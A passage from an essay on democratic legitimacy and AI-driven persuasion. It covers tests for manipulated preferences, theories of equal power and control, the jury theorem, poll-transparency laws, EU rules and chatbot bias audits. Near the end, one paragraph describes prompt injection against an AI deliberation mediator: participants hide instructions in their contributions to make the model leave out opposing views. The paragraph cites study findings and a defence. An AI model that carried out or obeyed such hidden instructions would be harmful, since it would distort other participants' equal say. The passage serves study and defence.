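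Preferences can also be bad even when rulers did not shape them. Schumpeter notes that the Empress Maria Theresa had to move cautiously in banning witch hunts because the ban went against the will of her people. She had not caused their belief in witches, but that was no reason for her to act on it.

A milder version requires only that people held the view before the ruler's latest campaign. Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, argues that the people someone represents can exist before the representation and still be partly its product. Earlier politics may have formed a voter's view of water charges, but we can still judge what the government does in February by the view she held in January. This version is workable, but it shows only how much the government changed people's views, not whether the change was objectionable.

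**Endorsement.** Another repair is to count a preference only if people who knew how they came to hold it could endorse that process. This rules out the staged search for weapons but allows the campaign for unleaded gasoline, since most people would not mind learning that scientists and officials had persuaded them with evidence about lead.

The main objection is that a ruler can shape what people endorse. If he has convinced his supporters that enemies surround the country and that leaders must sometimes deceive for its sake, they may learn of a lie and thank him for it. His legitimacy then still rests on attitudes he shaped, in this case attitudes towards his own methods. People can also reject an honest process because they dislike the person behind it. Their endorsement is therefore only as good a test as the conditions in which they decide, and they would need at least the full facts,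 time to think and someone outside the government to tell them what it left out.

**A fair chance for rivals.** The remaining repair is to check whether rival persuaders had a fair chance to reach the same people, without assessing individual minds. Druckman's experiments support this repair. So does a related idea in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, where Bagg justifies democratic institutions as the ones that any single group is least likely to capture.

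Competition doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs. *Thinking Through Democracy* quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski's complaint that theories of public deliberation never allow for someone with a true belief adopting a false one after talking to others. Equal airtime may not be fair either. In later experiments, Dennis Chong and Druckman found that when people heard two sides days or weeks apart, they tended to favor the one they had heard last. A ruler who chooses the date of a vote can therefore arrange for voters to hear the ruler's side last.

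### Four persuaders

Suppose 40 of every 100 people support a water charge and the government's campaign wins over 15 more. The repairs should at least distinguish between four ways the campaign could do this.

A truthful, open government argues under its own name and publishes accurate costs. It fails the strict independence test, because without the campaign the charge would have only 40 percent support. Most of the 15 could endorse how they were persuaded, since they heard a true case from someone they knew had a stake in the outcome. Rivals have a fair chance if they can reach the same people, but not if the government owns every television station.

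The hardest case is a truthful, secret government, which gives people the same accurate figures through accounts that pose as local residents. Few people today think Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wronged their readers by arguing for the American constitution under the name Publius in 1787 and 1788, but those readers knew the author's identity was hidden and could judge the arguments on their merits. Someone who reads 50 posts from apparent neighbors is also led to believe, falsely, that 50 neighbors support the charge. If that affected her decision, she probably couldn't endorse how she made it. Rivals could respond to the figures without being able to point out who was behind them.

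A lying government says the old pipes will poison people within a year, although its own engineers have told it otherwise. It fails the tests of independence and endorsement. It could pass the test of a fair chance for rivals if they have equal airtime, but equal airtime helps them little when only the government has the engineers' report.

Finally, suppose the opposition responds by lying that the charge will triple next year, and wins over 15 of the charge's original supporters. Support is back at 40 percent, so a poll would show no net change, but 30 people in 100 now hold their view because of a lie. Although the competition was perfectly even, almost none of those 30 could endorse how they reached their opinion.

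| | Independent of the ruler? | Could people endorse it? | Fair chance for rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and open | No | Yes | Yes, if they can reach the same people |
| Truthful but secret | No | No, if a false identity mattered | Only in part |
| Lying | No | No | Perhaps, if they can check the claim |
| Two matched liars | In total, but not for 30 people in 100 | No | Yes |

Strict independence fails as a condition of legitimacy because it doesn't distinguish an honest government from a lying one. Endorsement and a fair chance for rivals are both still necessary, but neither is enough alone. A ruler without rivals can teach people to endorse whatever he does. Competition between two liars can produce a result that nobody who understood it would accept, which is why endorsement is also needed. The only government that clearly meets both conditions is the truthful, open one whose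 rivals can answer it.

A critic could reply that no government would pass the tests, because every campaign contains some lies and most voters have believed one. This objection is fair if a single preference based on a lie is enough to fail, but much weaker if the tests apply to the majority as a whole. If 5 points of a law's support rest on a lie, the law would still have a majority without them if it started with 70 percent support, but not if it started with 52 percent.

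### What an instrument would have to record

Naidu's dashboard records whether people say they are satisfied. To show that a preference passes the two surviving tests, an instrument would also need to record what each person thought before the campaign, which messages reached them, who really sent and paid for those messages, and which of the central claims were false. It would need the same information about the other side's messages. Comparing recipients with a group chosen at random to receive none of the government's messages would show how much the campaign had changed opinion.

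Researchers could then test endorsement directly. Suppose they divide 20,000 people at random into four equal groups. One group learns how the government made and tested its messages and which claims were false. Another hears the opponents' best reply, a third gets both, and the last gets neither. Two weeks later, the researchers ask everyone about the water charge. Support might be:

| | No reply from opponents | Reply from opponents |
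|---|---|---|
| Not told about the campaign | 55% | 52% |
| Told about the campaign | 51% | 48% |

In this invented result, a majority still supports the charge after hearing either the facts about the campaign or the opponents' reply, but not after hearing both, so the government could not reasonably claim that the public supports it. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 2 points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, with 250 in each group, would have a margin of almost 9 points, which is too large to detect these differences.

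The test has limits. Support may fall because people are angry at the government, even if its argument was sound, and waiting two weeks only partly corrects for that. Support may also hold steady because years of propaganda have made people tolerant of deception, which a two-week experiment cannot undo.

The records are also dangerous, because a manipulative ruler would want a file of what each citizen believed, what they heard and what changed their mind. Recording only a sample of volunteers would be much safer than recording the whole population, and the government should not hold the data.

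Simulated respondents can't replace the volunteers. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that replacing human answers with AI-generated ones could cut opinion research off from the people it is supposed to represent. Even if a digital twin correctly predicted that a woman would accept how the government persuaded her, the prediction wouldn't count as her acceptance, just as a forecast of her vote wouldn't count as a vote.

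## Legitimacy as equal power, public reasoning and removable rulers

Many philosophers would deny that a government had the right to rule just because it could prove that its citizens had formed their opinions fairly and that it followed those opinions exactly. Some ask whether citizens have equal power, or any real control over what the government does. Others ask how well citizens reason together and whether they reach good decisions. A few ask only whether voters can get rid of their rulers.

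### An equal say

People disagree about justice, and therefore about how to treat everyone as an equal. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), the philosopher Thomas Christiano concludes that a society must treat its members as equals in a way that all of them can see, a principle he calls public equality. An equal say in common decisions is a large part of it, because someone who loses a vote on a water charge can still see that her vote counted as much as anyone else's. In the book he was defending, *The Constitution of Equality*, he also says that people make mistakes and are biased when they think about their interests and about justice. Anyone who decided alone would therefore probably favor their own interests, perhaps without noticing.

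Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, also defends equal power. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) rejects the argument that democracy is justified because "it gives people what they want". In a later book, Kolodny (2023) argues that people have claims against inferiority, meaning that nobody should stand above or below anybody else. A person who makes the laws alone, however kind, stands above everyone who has to obey them.

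A queen could have a system that reads every citizen's views without error and weights them equally, and she could always do what the majority wants. The system would treat her subjects as equals, but only as sources of information. She would still decide what to ask, whether to follow the answer, and whether to keep the system running. By Kolodny's standard, that makes her their superior even if she never ignores them. Christiano's standard also requires that her subjects be able to see that they count equally, which they can't do without a way to check the weights.

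Like the queen, elected legislators have far more power than ordinary citizens, but citizens choose them with equal votes and can replace them. The queen's defenders could propose a law that forces her to follow the readings. She would then no longer stand above her subjects in the same way, but whoever ran the system might.

Christiano argues that a democratic decision loses its authority when it clearly violates core democratic rights, and that barring even one innocent citizen from an election or two would be such a violation. On his account, a majority vote to hand power to the queen and abolish all future elections would therefore create no duty to obey.

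Persuasion threatens equal power even where everyone can vote. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, Christiano argues that people also need informational power, the ability to understand political information and to spread it. He imagines employers who learn about law and politics at work because their business depends on it, and employees who only follow orders and learn much less. The same targeted message might give an employer a useful hint but manipulate an employee. He proposes changing working life so that more people learn about politics at work.

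Christiano, writing before the large chatbot experiments, doubted that algorithmic targeting was as new as others claimed, since canvassers have long kept notes on voters. The experiments support his doubt, because personalization added little to persuasion. They suggest that the inequality lies more in who can reach millions of people. In *Replies*, Kolodny accepts that people can have a complaint about inferiority when others have more influence over the shared ideas through which a society understands itself. The owner of a popular chatbot could have that kind of influence without holding office.

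*Democracy and Social Equality* objects that unequal political power is connected to social inequality only contingently, if at all. An air traffic controller, for example, gives pilots orders without being their social superior. The example gives us a good reason not to treat every difference in power as an insult, but it is a weaker defense of the queen's power, which covers everything and has no end, unlike a controller's authority over one task during a shift.

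### Being read and being in control

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit is more concerned with control than with status. His book *On the People's Terms* argues that a state can coerce people without dominating them if they share equally in controlling those in power. In his sense, people are dominated when someone has a power to interfere with them that they don't control, whether or not anyone uses it. A master who asked his slaves every evening what they wanted and then gave it to them would still dominate them, because he could stop whenever he chose.

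Pettit (2013), in *Democratic control*, says that control takes more than influence. Someone waving their arms in an intersection influences the traffic but only causes chaos, while a police officer controls it because the cars go where she directs them. In Pettit's view, the people control a state only if their influence is "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious" and pushes the state in a direction they find acceptable. Roughly, each person must have a share of the influence, it must not depend on anyone else's goodwill, and it must work.

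A government survey could give everyone a share of influence over policy, so that policy changed when their answers did. But that influence would last only as long as the ruler chose to listen. Citizens would have control only if they could change policy without the ruler's consent.

Persuasion threatens people's control over the direction of policy rather than their influence on it. If a government raises support for a water charge from 40 to 55 percent and then obeys the majority, people's votes still influence policy, but the government has chosen its direction.

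Pettit also proposes a "tough-luck test", under which people who lose a political decision should be able to put it down to bad luck rather than to a hostile power over them. The handout *Democracy what why how* (2025) presents this as an improvement on asking whether "the popular will" is in power. Suppose officials put a region's new waste dump in a village because a model predicted that it would complain the least. The residents could not put this down to bad luck, as they could if officials had applied published criteria and the village could contest the choice. A more accurate model would only make it easier for officials to target people who are unlikely to resist.

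Measuring opinion can also strengthen citizens' control over government. An IEET article on Pettit's theory describes the problem of a "sticky minority", such as a religious group that loses vote after vote. Suppose a survey on 50 recent decisions found that one such group had got its way on only three. Elections would not reveal this, but the group could use the figure in court or in parliament. This works only if the group can get the data and has somewhere to take its complaint.

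Voters can together remove a government against its will, whereas survey respondents, however many, can only inform it. This is true even though one voter almost never changes a result, which is why critics say that control by millions of people is too weak to matter. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, finds that his ideal and Kolodny's favor different institutions. Both ideals still give reason to object to rule by the well-informed queen.

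### Reasoning in public

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) that laws are legitimate only if everyone they affect could agree to them in free and reasoned discussion. Citizens first argue informally, in newspapers, associations and conversations, and parliaments then turn the results into law. Opinions matter in this theory because people have had to defend them to others, which they don't have to do when a system collects their opinions and acts on them immediately.

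Persuasive AI creates a different problem, because the persuasion may go only one way. When a woman discusses the water charge with her neighbor, either of them may change their mind. If she discusses it with the government's chatbot, her arguments can't change the government's position unless officials read them and are willing to drop the charge. The chatbot may give her excellent reasons, but the government chose them because they persuaded people in tests, and would choose others if those were more persuasive.

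AI might also improve public discussion, which has never come close to Habermas's ideal. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas Machine", a system that reads a group's opinions and criticisms and drafts a statement the group might accept. Participants generally preferred its drafts to those of human mediators. The system supported participants' reasoning rather than replacing it, because they still had to state their views and respond to each other's criticisms.

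Another way to get reasoned opinions is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Revel and Pénigaud explain that organizers question a representative sample, let its members study and discuss an issue in small groups, and then question them again. The second set of answers is supposed to show what the whole public would think if it had the same opportunity.

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to making such results binding. Suppose 500 people attend, and support for the water charge rises from 40 to 60 percent among them but stays at 40 percent in the rest of the country. If parliament then introduces the charge because of the poll, most people must obey a law that they oppose and that was passed because of arguments they never heard. Lafont calls this blind deference, and she sees the same fault in leaving decisions to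 experts. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, she would use such groups to support wider participation rather than give them power to decide. The 500 could, for example, publish what changed their minds, so that everyone else could debate it.

Her objection applies even more strongly to simulation. Revel and Pénigaud mention proposals to simulate citizens' assemblies and use the outcomes to decide what values AI systems should follow. A simulated assembly lacks even the participants who, in a real one, have thought the matter through.

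Lafont's critics answer that everyone in a complex society has to defer to others, and that deference isn't blind if people judge for themselves whom to trust and how far. As Christiano notes, a patient who takes a prescribed medicine acts on good information even though the doctor has most of it. A voter can likewise ask a chatbot to explain a tax bill without giving up her own judgment. Lafont can accept much of this, since she distinguishes informational deference from political deference. But while a patient who doubts one doctor can see another, a second opinion may be worth little if most voters ask the same two chatbots.

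### The jury theorem and one shared adviser

Democracy may also be valuable because it tends to produce good decisions. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved what people now call the jury theorem. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, that each voter is right with probability p, which is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent of one another. With an odd number n of voters, the majority is right with probability

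sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of [n!/(k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which a majority is right. If each voter is independently right 51 percent of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74 percent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 percent. If all the voters follow one source that is right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right 51 percent of the time, however many voters there are.

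Surprisingly few followers can cause most of this damage. In the next table, some of the 10,001 voters copy a source that is right 51 percent of the time, and the rest judge independently and are each right equally often.

| Share of voters who copy the source | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 1 percent | 92% |
| 2 percent | 75% |
| 3 percent | 58% |
| 5 percent | 51% |
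| All | 51% |

If 10,000 people vote independently and each has a 51 percent chance of being right, the correct side leads by only about 200 votes on average. Five hundred people who all vote for the wrong side can easily overturn that lead. Nearly 5 percent of British voters consulted a chatbot in May 2026, but they didn't all use the same one, get the same answer or follow its advice, so the real effect was certainly much smaller than in the table.

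The theorem also implies that if misleading persuasion lowered each independent voter's accuracy from 51 to 49 percent, the majority of 10,001 such voters would be right about 2 percent of the time instead of 98.

A good shared source can also help. If everyone copied a source that was right 90 percent of the time, a majority vote among 1,001 people would be right more often than if they judged independently, but a vote among 10,001 would be right less often. Voters were never fully independent, since many read the same newspapers. The danger therefore depends on how accurate the shared source is and whether anyone can tell when it is wrong. Many political questions also have no correct answer, so Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't apply to them.

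The American philosopher David Estlund also ties democracy's authority to good decisions, but he considers the jury theorem irrelevant to the case for democracy. He argues that citizens should obey democratic laws partly because they come from a procedure that tends to do better than chance, in a way that all reasonable people could recognize. The procedure does better because its participants try to work out what is best. Estlund calls this view epistemic proceduralism and contrasts it with Christiano's, which relies on visible equality and so needs no claim that the decisions are good.

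Any theory of democracy that values good decisions has to explain why the wisest people, or the wisest machine, should not decide instead. Estlund calls rule by the wise epistocracy, and says philosophers should take seriously the possibility that there is no good democratic answer to it. His answer, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), is that knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to command: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that a claim to rule must be acceptable to all reasonable people, and they disagree about who is wise.

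Better AI would make this answer harder to accept, but would not refute it. Anyone can test a chess program by playing against it, but there is no such test of who best balances farmers' need for cheap water against towns' need for new pipes. If an AI system has a better answer, its owners can publish the reasons for it and let voters decide whether to adopt it.

### Rulers who can lose

Supporters of minimal theories of democracy expect much less of voters. Schumpeter required only that politicians compete for votes. The political scientist William Riker went further in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), arguing that elections do not reveal what the people want, because the choice of voting rule can decide the winner. In his view, elections only let voters remove officials, a power he called "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto".

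Adam Przeworski defines democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections". Its great advantage is that people can change their government without killing each other. *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025) draws on his explanation that the losers accept defeat because they have a reasonable prospect of winning later.

For example, suppose a party that has just lost an election values each term in office at 10 points and looks four terms ahead, including the one it just lost. If it accepts defeat, it can compete in three later elections. With a 40 percent chance of winning each, it expects 12 points (3 × 0.4 × 10). If it takes up arms, it has a 30 percent chance of holding office for all four terms but loses 5 points from the fighting, so it expects 7 points (0.3 × 40 − 5). The party does better to accept defeat. But if its chance of winning each later election falls to 10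 percent, accepting defeat is worth only 3 points, and it does better to fight.

Of the theories considered here, the minimal ones give the least reason to object to persuasion, because they don't assume that voters are well informed or that their opinions are their own. If a clever campaign wins 55 percent of the vote, Riker would not object as long as the same people can vote the winners out next time. Under these theories, persuasion becomes a problem only when it makes one side's hold on power nearly permanent. In the example, this happens when the losing party's chance of winning drops below about 23 percent, even if every vote is counted honestly.

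The loss of a binding vote matters most under the minimal theories, because they offer no reason to support a system in which voters can't remove their rulers. A country without elections could still have free debate, which Habermas would value, or wise decisions, which Estlund would count as a merit.

Przeworski argued that even a coin toss could keep the peace, provided both sides expected to win sometimes. In principle, an AI measurement of public opinion that automatically removed unpopular rulers could do the same. Everyone can see how a coin lands, but the losers would have to trust the AI measurement, and the ruler would have to be unable to alter it or switch it off. Przeworski also thought that losers take a vote as a warning of how many people they would face in a fight. They would take an AI measurement that way only if they believed it.

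A weakness of the minimal view is that nobody can be sure a ruler is removable until he loses. Przeworski and his colleagues once classified Botswana as a dictatorship because its ruling party had never lost an election, although the elections seemed fair. The party, which had governed since independence in 1966, lost in 2024, and the president conceded. Hungarians similarly had no proof that they could remove Orbán until he left office in 2026, after 16 years.

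The view also gives little basis for objecting to a ruler who wins honestly counted votes by lying. It is still the easiest view to defend against people who care only about results. Bagg notes that supporters of alternatives such as the "China model" present them as more efficient ways to get growth or environmental protection. He thinks it only helps their case to answer them with faith in the will of the people. It is more persuasive to say that every system sometimes gets bad rulers and that a binding vote is the safest known way to remove them.

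### Keeping language models out of formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali (2024) use several of these arguments in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* They consider proposals to have language models summarize what citizens say, combine their opinions, and even represent voters by predicting what they would choose. They conclude that governments should keep language models "well clear" of formal democratic decisions.

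One of their reasons is that some parts of democracy, such as casting one's own vote, are valuable in themselves, not only for what they produce. Another is that citizens have conflicting interests and values and unequal power. The losers have little reason to accept the result unless it comes from a procedure they can see is fair, and a model's prediction of their preferences isn't such a procedure.

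Lazar and Manuali also doubt that such stand-ins would keep the benefits of the jury theorem. Ten thousand stand-ins that run on one model are likely to share its mistakes, so in the worst case they would be no more reliable than a single voter.

They are more hopeful about the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information and form groups. For instance, a model could help a tenants' association understand a housing bill. If the model makes a mistake there, other people can point it out before anyone makes a decision.

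The boundary between formal and informal uses is not always clear. Suppose a parliamentary committee must consider 100,000 comments on the water charge, and its staff have a model summarize them. The legislators still vote, so the decision is formally theirs, but they may never learn of one farming district's objections if the summary leaves them out. Banning the model would not solve this, since an overworked clerk could leave them out too. It matters more that the district can find out about the omission and complain before the vote.

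### The politics that the debate leaves out

Farrell and Han think that much of the debate about AI and democracy has the wrong starting point. In their view, researchers and AI companies can imagine "democracy without politics" because they concentrate on randomly chosen citizens who discuss an issue calmly and reach a sensible answer, and neglect parties, social movements and other organized groups that compete for power.

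In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Henry Farrell gives the example of OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in democratic decisions about how AI should behave. OpenAI wanted a broadly representative group to discuss questions such as whether AI should criticize public figures, but the results would not bind the company. Farrell notes that the call left out questions closer to OpenAI's business, such as who decides on new releases and who gets the money.

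Farrell borrows his main argument from Hanna Pitkin, who compared one idea of representation to a map. An assembly that resembles the public can give accurate information about it, as a map does about a country. But the public has not authorized the assembly to act and can't hold it to account afterwards. The same is true of an opinion dashboard, however good. Farrell points out that this may suit those in charge, because they can ignore inconvenient results.

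Farrell and Han would rather study lasting groups that form around shared problems. One of their examples is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, 46 Islamic centers and community organizations, and 500 child-care centers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members and parts of its rural base supported the ruling. Its leaders had met regularly for years to negotiate their differences, and they decided to stay together. In 2023 they helped pass a large package of social legislation, although its supporters had only a one-vote majority in the state senate.

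Farrell and Han worry that AI could weaken such groups. A campaign that sends a different message to each kind of voter may win an election, but its supporters have no ties to each other and may scatter at the first serious disagreement. The evidence for this is thin, and they present the idea as a subject for research. They also acknowledge that strong organizations can be dangerous, since civic groups in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. Random assemblies include people whom no organization speaks for, an advantage that Farrell and Han perhaps undervalue.

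Their criticism is nevertheless right that better measurement can't replace the work of deciding what to do about a disagreement. A survey of ISAIAH's members in 2022 would have correctly found them divided over abortion. Working out how to respond to that division took people who knew each other and expected to need each other again.

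## Rules and designs that would spread the advantage

Unlike governments and large companies, a coalition such as ISAIAH can't survey a whole state every week or test a message on thousands of people before sending it, though it can learn what its members think by meeting them. Some proposals would make governments and large companies publish what they learn about the public, others would restrict how they persuade it, and others would give citizens similar tools. Nearly all the proposals target two premises of the argument about lasting power: that a few people have much better access to these tools, and that nobody can offset their advantage.

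### Publishing government polls

Under Canada's *Library and Archives of Canada Act* (2004), a federal department that pays a company to research public opinion must send a written report to Library and Archives Canada within six months of the end of data collection. Parliament added this duty in 2006. The archive puts the reports online, and its *Requirements for submitting public opinion research final reports* set out what they must contain. An opposition party or a journalist can read the exact questions, full tables of results, response rate and price. Another law stops departments from avoiding the duty by receiving the results only orally.

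The company must also certify that its report contains nothing about voting intentions, party preferences or the ratings of parties and their leaders. This may protect rivals more than publication does, because a prime minister who wants to know where their party is losing votes has to pay for the answer out of party funds, as the opposition does.

The duty's main weakness is the delay it allows. A department that finishes a survey in January can wait until July to report it, and by then the government may have acted on the results and won an election. Publishing the results on a fixed day each month would be fairer.

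Germany had no such duty, and its government released confidential opinion reports only after a lawsuit. In September 2012 Malte Spitz, a Green politician, asked the government's press office for two of them. The office refused, he sued, and it reluctantly agreed, but it let him copy the reports only by hand. He and two journalists from *Der Spiegel* eventually obtained 125 reports from 2009 to 2013, totaling more than 10,000 pages. Each was addressed to Chancellor Angela Merkel and went to her whole cabinet.

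Hager and Hilbig, in *Does Public Opinion Affect Political Speech?*, used these reports to study how secret polls affect the politicians who read them. They compared what cabinet members said just before and just after each report arrived. Arrival dates depended on a slow procurement process, so they should have had little to do with the news. After a report, cabinet members' statements moved toward majority opinion by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Cabinet members talked more about the subjects the public cared about most but kept their positions on them. They changed their positions on less prominent subjects, where a change was less likely to embarrass them.

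The effect is small, and it concerns speeches, not laws. A minister who started saying what most people wanted to hear but governed as before would produce the same result. Voters could more easily tell whether this was happening if they could read the reports.

The German government has since become more open. It answered a freedom of information request in about a month, releasing the complete figures from surveys of 2013 free of charge (Bundesregierung, 2022). The Bundestag's *Meinungsumfragen der Bundesregierung* (2026) lists 127 surveys that federal authorities commissioned in 2024 and 2025, including one that ran nearly every week. It gives their titles, dates and polling firms, but the government restricts access to the price of each. Someone still has to request this information, as the opposition party AfD did in this case. The list also leaves out studies of the effect of a single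 product or measure, because a decree from 1977 doesn't count them as opinion surveys. Some evaluations of publicity campaigns appear anyway, but a government could use this definition to keep many of its message tests off the list.

### Covering monitoring and simulation

Canada's duty applies only to research under contract, so it doesn't cover civil servants who use a language model to analyze a million complaints themselves. The Government of Canada's *DAOD 2008-9, Public Opinion Research*, an instruction for the defence department, repeats a directive's list of activities that the government doesn't treat as opinion research, including consultations, behavioral research and "secondary data analysis" (analyzing data already collected). A simulation built from old surveys would probably count as secondary data analysis. The Secrétariat du Conseil du Trésor du Canada's *Directive sur la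 gestion des communications et de l’image de marque* (2025) has updated the directive that the list comes from, so the exclusions may have changed.

A better law would define the duty to publish by purpose, so that it covered any publicly funded government estimate of what the public thinks or would think. For monitoring, officials would publish weekly totals for each subject and the software's error rates. For a simulation, they would publish the model, its instructions and a comparison with human answers, and label the result as a prediction. For message tests, they would publish every version and how well it did. If a government had tested 20 arguments for a water charge and found that fear of poisoned pipes worked best, its opponents could point this out.

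Publication can also make the data worse. *A model of public opinion management* (Patacconi and Vikander, 2014) shows mathematically that secrecy is never best for citizens, but governments may be tempted to interfere with how an agency gathers information. A minister who would have to publish that 60 percent of people oppose the water charge might not ask the question. An independent statistics office could reduce this problem by asking a standard set of questions every month, whether or not ministers wanted the answers.

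A governing party could still buy its own research, and a chatbot company may still learn more from its users' conversations than any ministry learns from surveys. Lawmakers could require chatbot companies to publish how often people ask about each political subject. This would help the opposition in a free country, but in a dictatorship it would mostly help the police, since the opposition could do little with the figures.

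### The European Union's rules

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Every political advertisement must carry a label that names its sponsor, and a notice must explain who paid, how much, and whether the sponsor targeted particular people. Online, sponsors may use personal data for targeting only if people have explicitly agreed to that use, and they may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before a vote.

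Experiments have found that personalization adds little to persuasion, so the labels probably matter more than the limits on targeting. But the regulation's most visible effect so far, which its drafters did not intend, is that Google and Meta withdrew from political advertising. This hurt the governing party in Hungary, but elsewhere it could hurt new parties, which have few followers and little television time and may only be able to reach strangers through cheap online advertisements.

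The regulation is poorly suited to chatbots. A party's chatbot probably counts as political advertising, but a general-purpose chatbot that favors one party because of its training data probably doesn't, since nobody designed it to influence a vote. Official government information is also exempt unless it is designed to influence a vote or a legislative process, and officials can always deny that it is.

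Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The harm requirement makes the ban hard to use in politics. If a chatbot's false claims lead a woman to vote for a different candidate, a court would have to decide what harm she or anyone else has suffered.

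The Act also treats AI intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, so its developers must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. This category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organizing a campaign. It would therefore include a chatbot that argues with voters, but probably not a simulation of 10,000 voters used to choose the chatbot's arguments. The requirements were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so they may come too late for several national elections.

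### Auditing chatbots for political bias

Auditors usually test a chatbot for bias by sending it pairs of opposing requests, such as to write an essay for a tax cut and one against it, and comparing the answers for quality and willingness to help. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of this kind that anyone can run. The company used one of its own models to grade the answers, so the grading was hardly independent.

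A chatbot can pass such a test and still push its users in one direction. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) instead measures chatbots' effect on people, using deliberative polls as the standard for acceptable influence. It covers 65 proposals, on subjects such as taxes, energy and chatbots themselves, for which earlier deliberative polls had recorded how Americans changed their minds after balanced briefings and discussion. In the study, 4,088 paid participants each talked with one of six chatbots. Three-quarters discussed some of these proposals, and the rest, the control group, discussed travel. The chatbots had no instructions to persuade anyone.

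People's views of the proposals moved by about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. The average view tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, while participants who had discussed travel showed no such pattern. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary chatbots can inform people rather than just steer them. But the deliberative polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, and the chatbots left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than a human opponent would, though they did not test this.

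The six chatbots influenced people in very similar ways. That is reassuring if the worry is a hidden bias in one company's model, but it also means that the same mistake could reach the users of all six. An average over 65 proposals could also hide a deliberate bias, because a company that tilted its chatbot only on the regulation of AI companies would barely change its overall score. Hewitt's team recommends investigating any large difference on a single question, especially one that benefits the chatbot's maker.

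The benchmark also needs recent deliberative polls, which are expensive. The researchers left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll on it. A company with a stake in the result could pay for new polls or help write the briefings, so the money and the briefings should come from groups with no such stake.

Whoever defines neutrality can misuse an audit. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. A government could use such a standard to push companies toward its own views. It would be safer to have several auditors with different politics who all have access to the same models and can't order changes.

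### Forbidding secret persuasion by governments

The US Congress has long barred federal agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorized. The ban covers truthful messages as well as false ones. In 2015 Congress's audit office found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule. The agency had written a message supporting its clean-water policy and arranged for supporters to post it from their own accounts, so readers could not tell that the government had written it. The agency disputed the finding.

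Such bans work only if somebody finds out when they are broken. A government that wanted to run a thousand fake accounts posing as people's neighbors used to need hundreds of employees, any of whom might talk to a journalist. With AI it may need only a handful. A law could therefore require agencies to give an outside auditor a list of every automated account they run. An agency could still leave some out, but then each official involved would be breaking a clear rule, and a whistleblower would have an easier case to prove.

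In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman proposes heavy penalties for anyone, in or out of government, who pays for or runs large numbers of fake AI citizens. He also wants machine-readable marks on AI-made political content, though he concedes that newer AI can erase them. Legislation is also slow. Chile passed a computer crime law in 1993 but did not add phishing until 2022, and Altman says the new version still hardly mentions manipulation by AI.

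### Cooling-off periods

Altman would also require a period of moderated public debate between the day a citizens' initiative qualifies for the ballot and the day of the vote. The delay would give opponents time to answer and journalists time to find out who paid for the signatures.

A delay should also help because most of the effect of persuasion fades within months. But a campaign that knows the date of the vote can save its money and persuade people in the last two weeks. A delay wouldn't prevent this, though it would still protect voters from a sudden surge of signatures.

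A second vote would deal with this better. In Nevada, an initiative that amends the state constitution must pass at two general elections in a row. About 53 percent of voters approved open primaries and ranked-choice voting in 2022, but about 53 percent rejected them in 2024, so the amendment failed. The same rule would have stopped the president in the earlier example, who lost her majority within a year of winning the power to choose judges.

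Requiring a second vote also protects bad rules that already exist. Hungary's new government would have needed much longer to undo what Fidesz had done if every change had required two votes two years apart. One compromise is to require a second vote only for changes that make a government harder to remove, such as longer terms or new powers over courts and elections. Courts would most likely decide which changes qualify, and a government trying to entrench itself would want to control those courts.

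### AI mediators

Another approach is to help less powerful people find out what they have in common. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, uses one language model to draft many statements for a small group. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the program picks the draft that would win a vote under those rankings. In tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time.

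The strongest argument for such a tool is that it gives ordinary people knowledge that mostly only leaders have had. The members of a tenants' association could learn together, in an evening, which demands all of them would support.

However, the operator can influence the outcome without members noticing, by controlling which proposals the mediator offers. Suppose most of a group would accept either delaying the water charge or exempting poor households from it. If the mediator offers only the delay, the group will probably endorse it and never learn that it would also have accepted the exemption. The operator could reduce this risk by showing members all the drafts and letting them add their own.

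Participants can also cheat by hiding instructions to the model inside an ordinary contribution, for example to leave out an opposing view. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied these prompt injection attacks using data from a British deliberation experiment and found that their success depended on how opinions were divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. Training the model to reason about the opinions made it more resistant.

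### AI representatives

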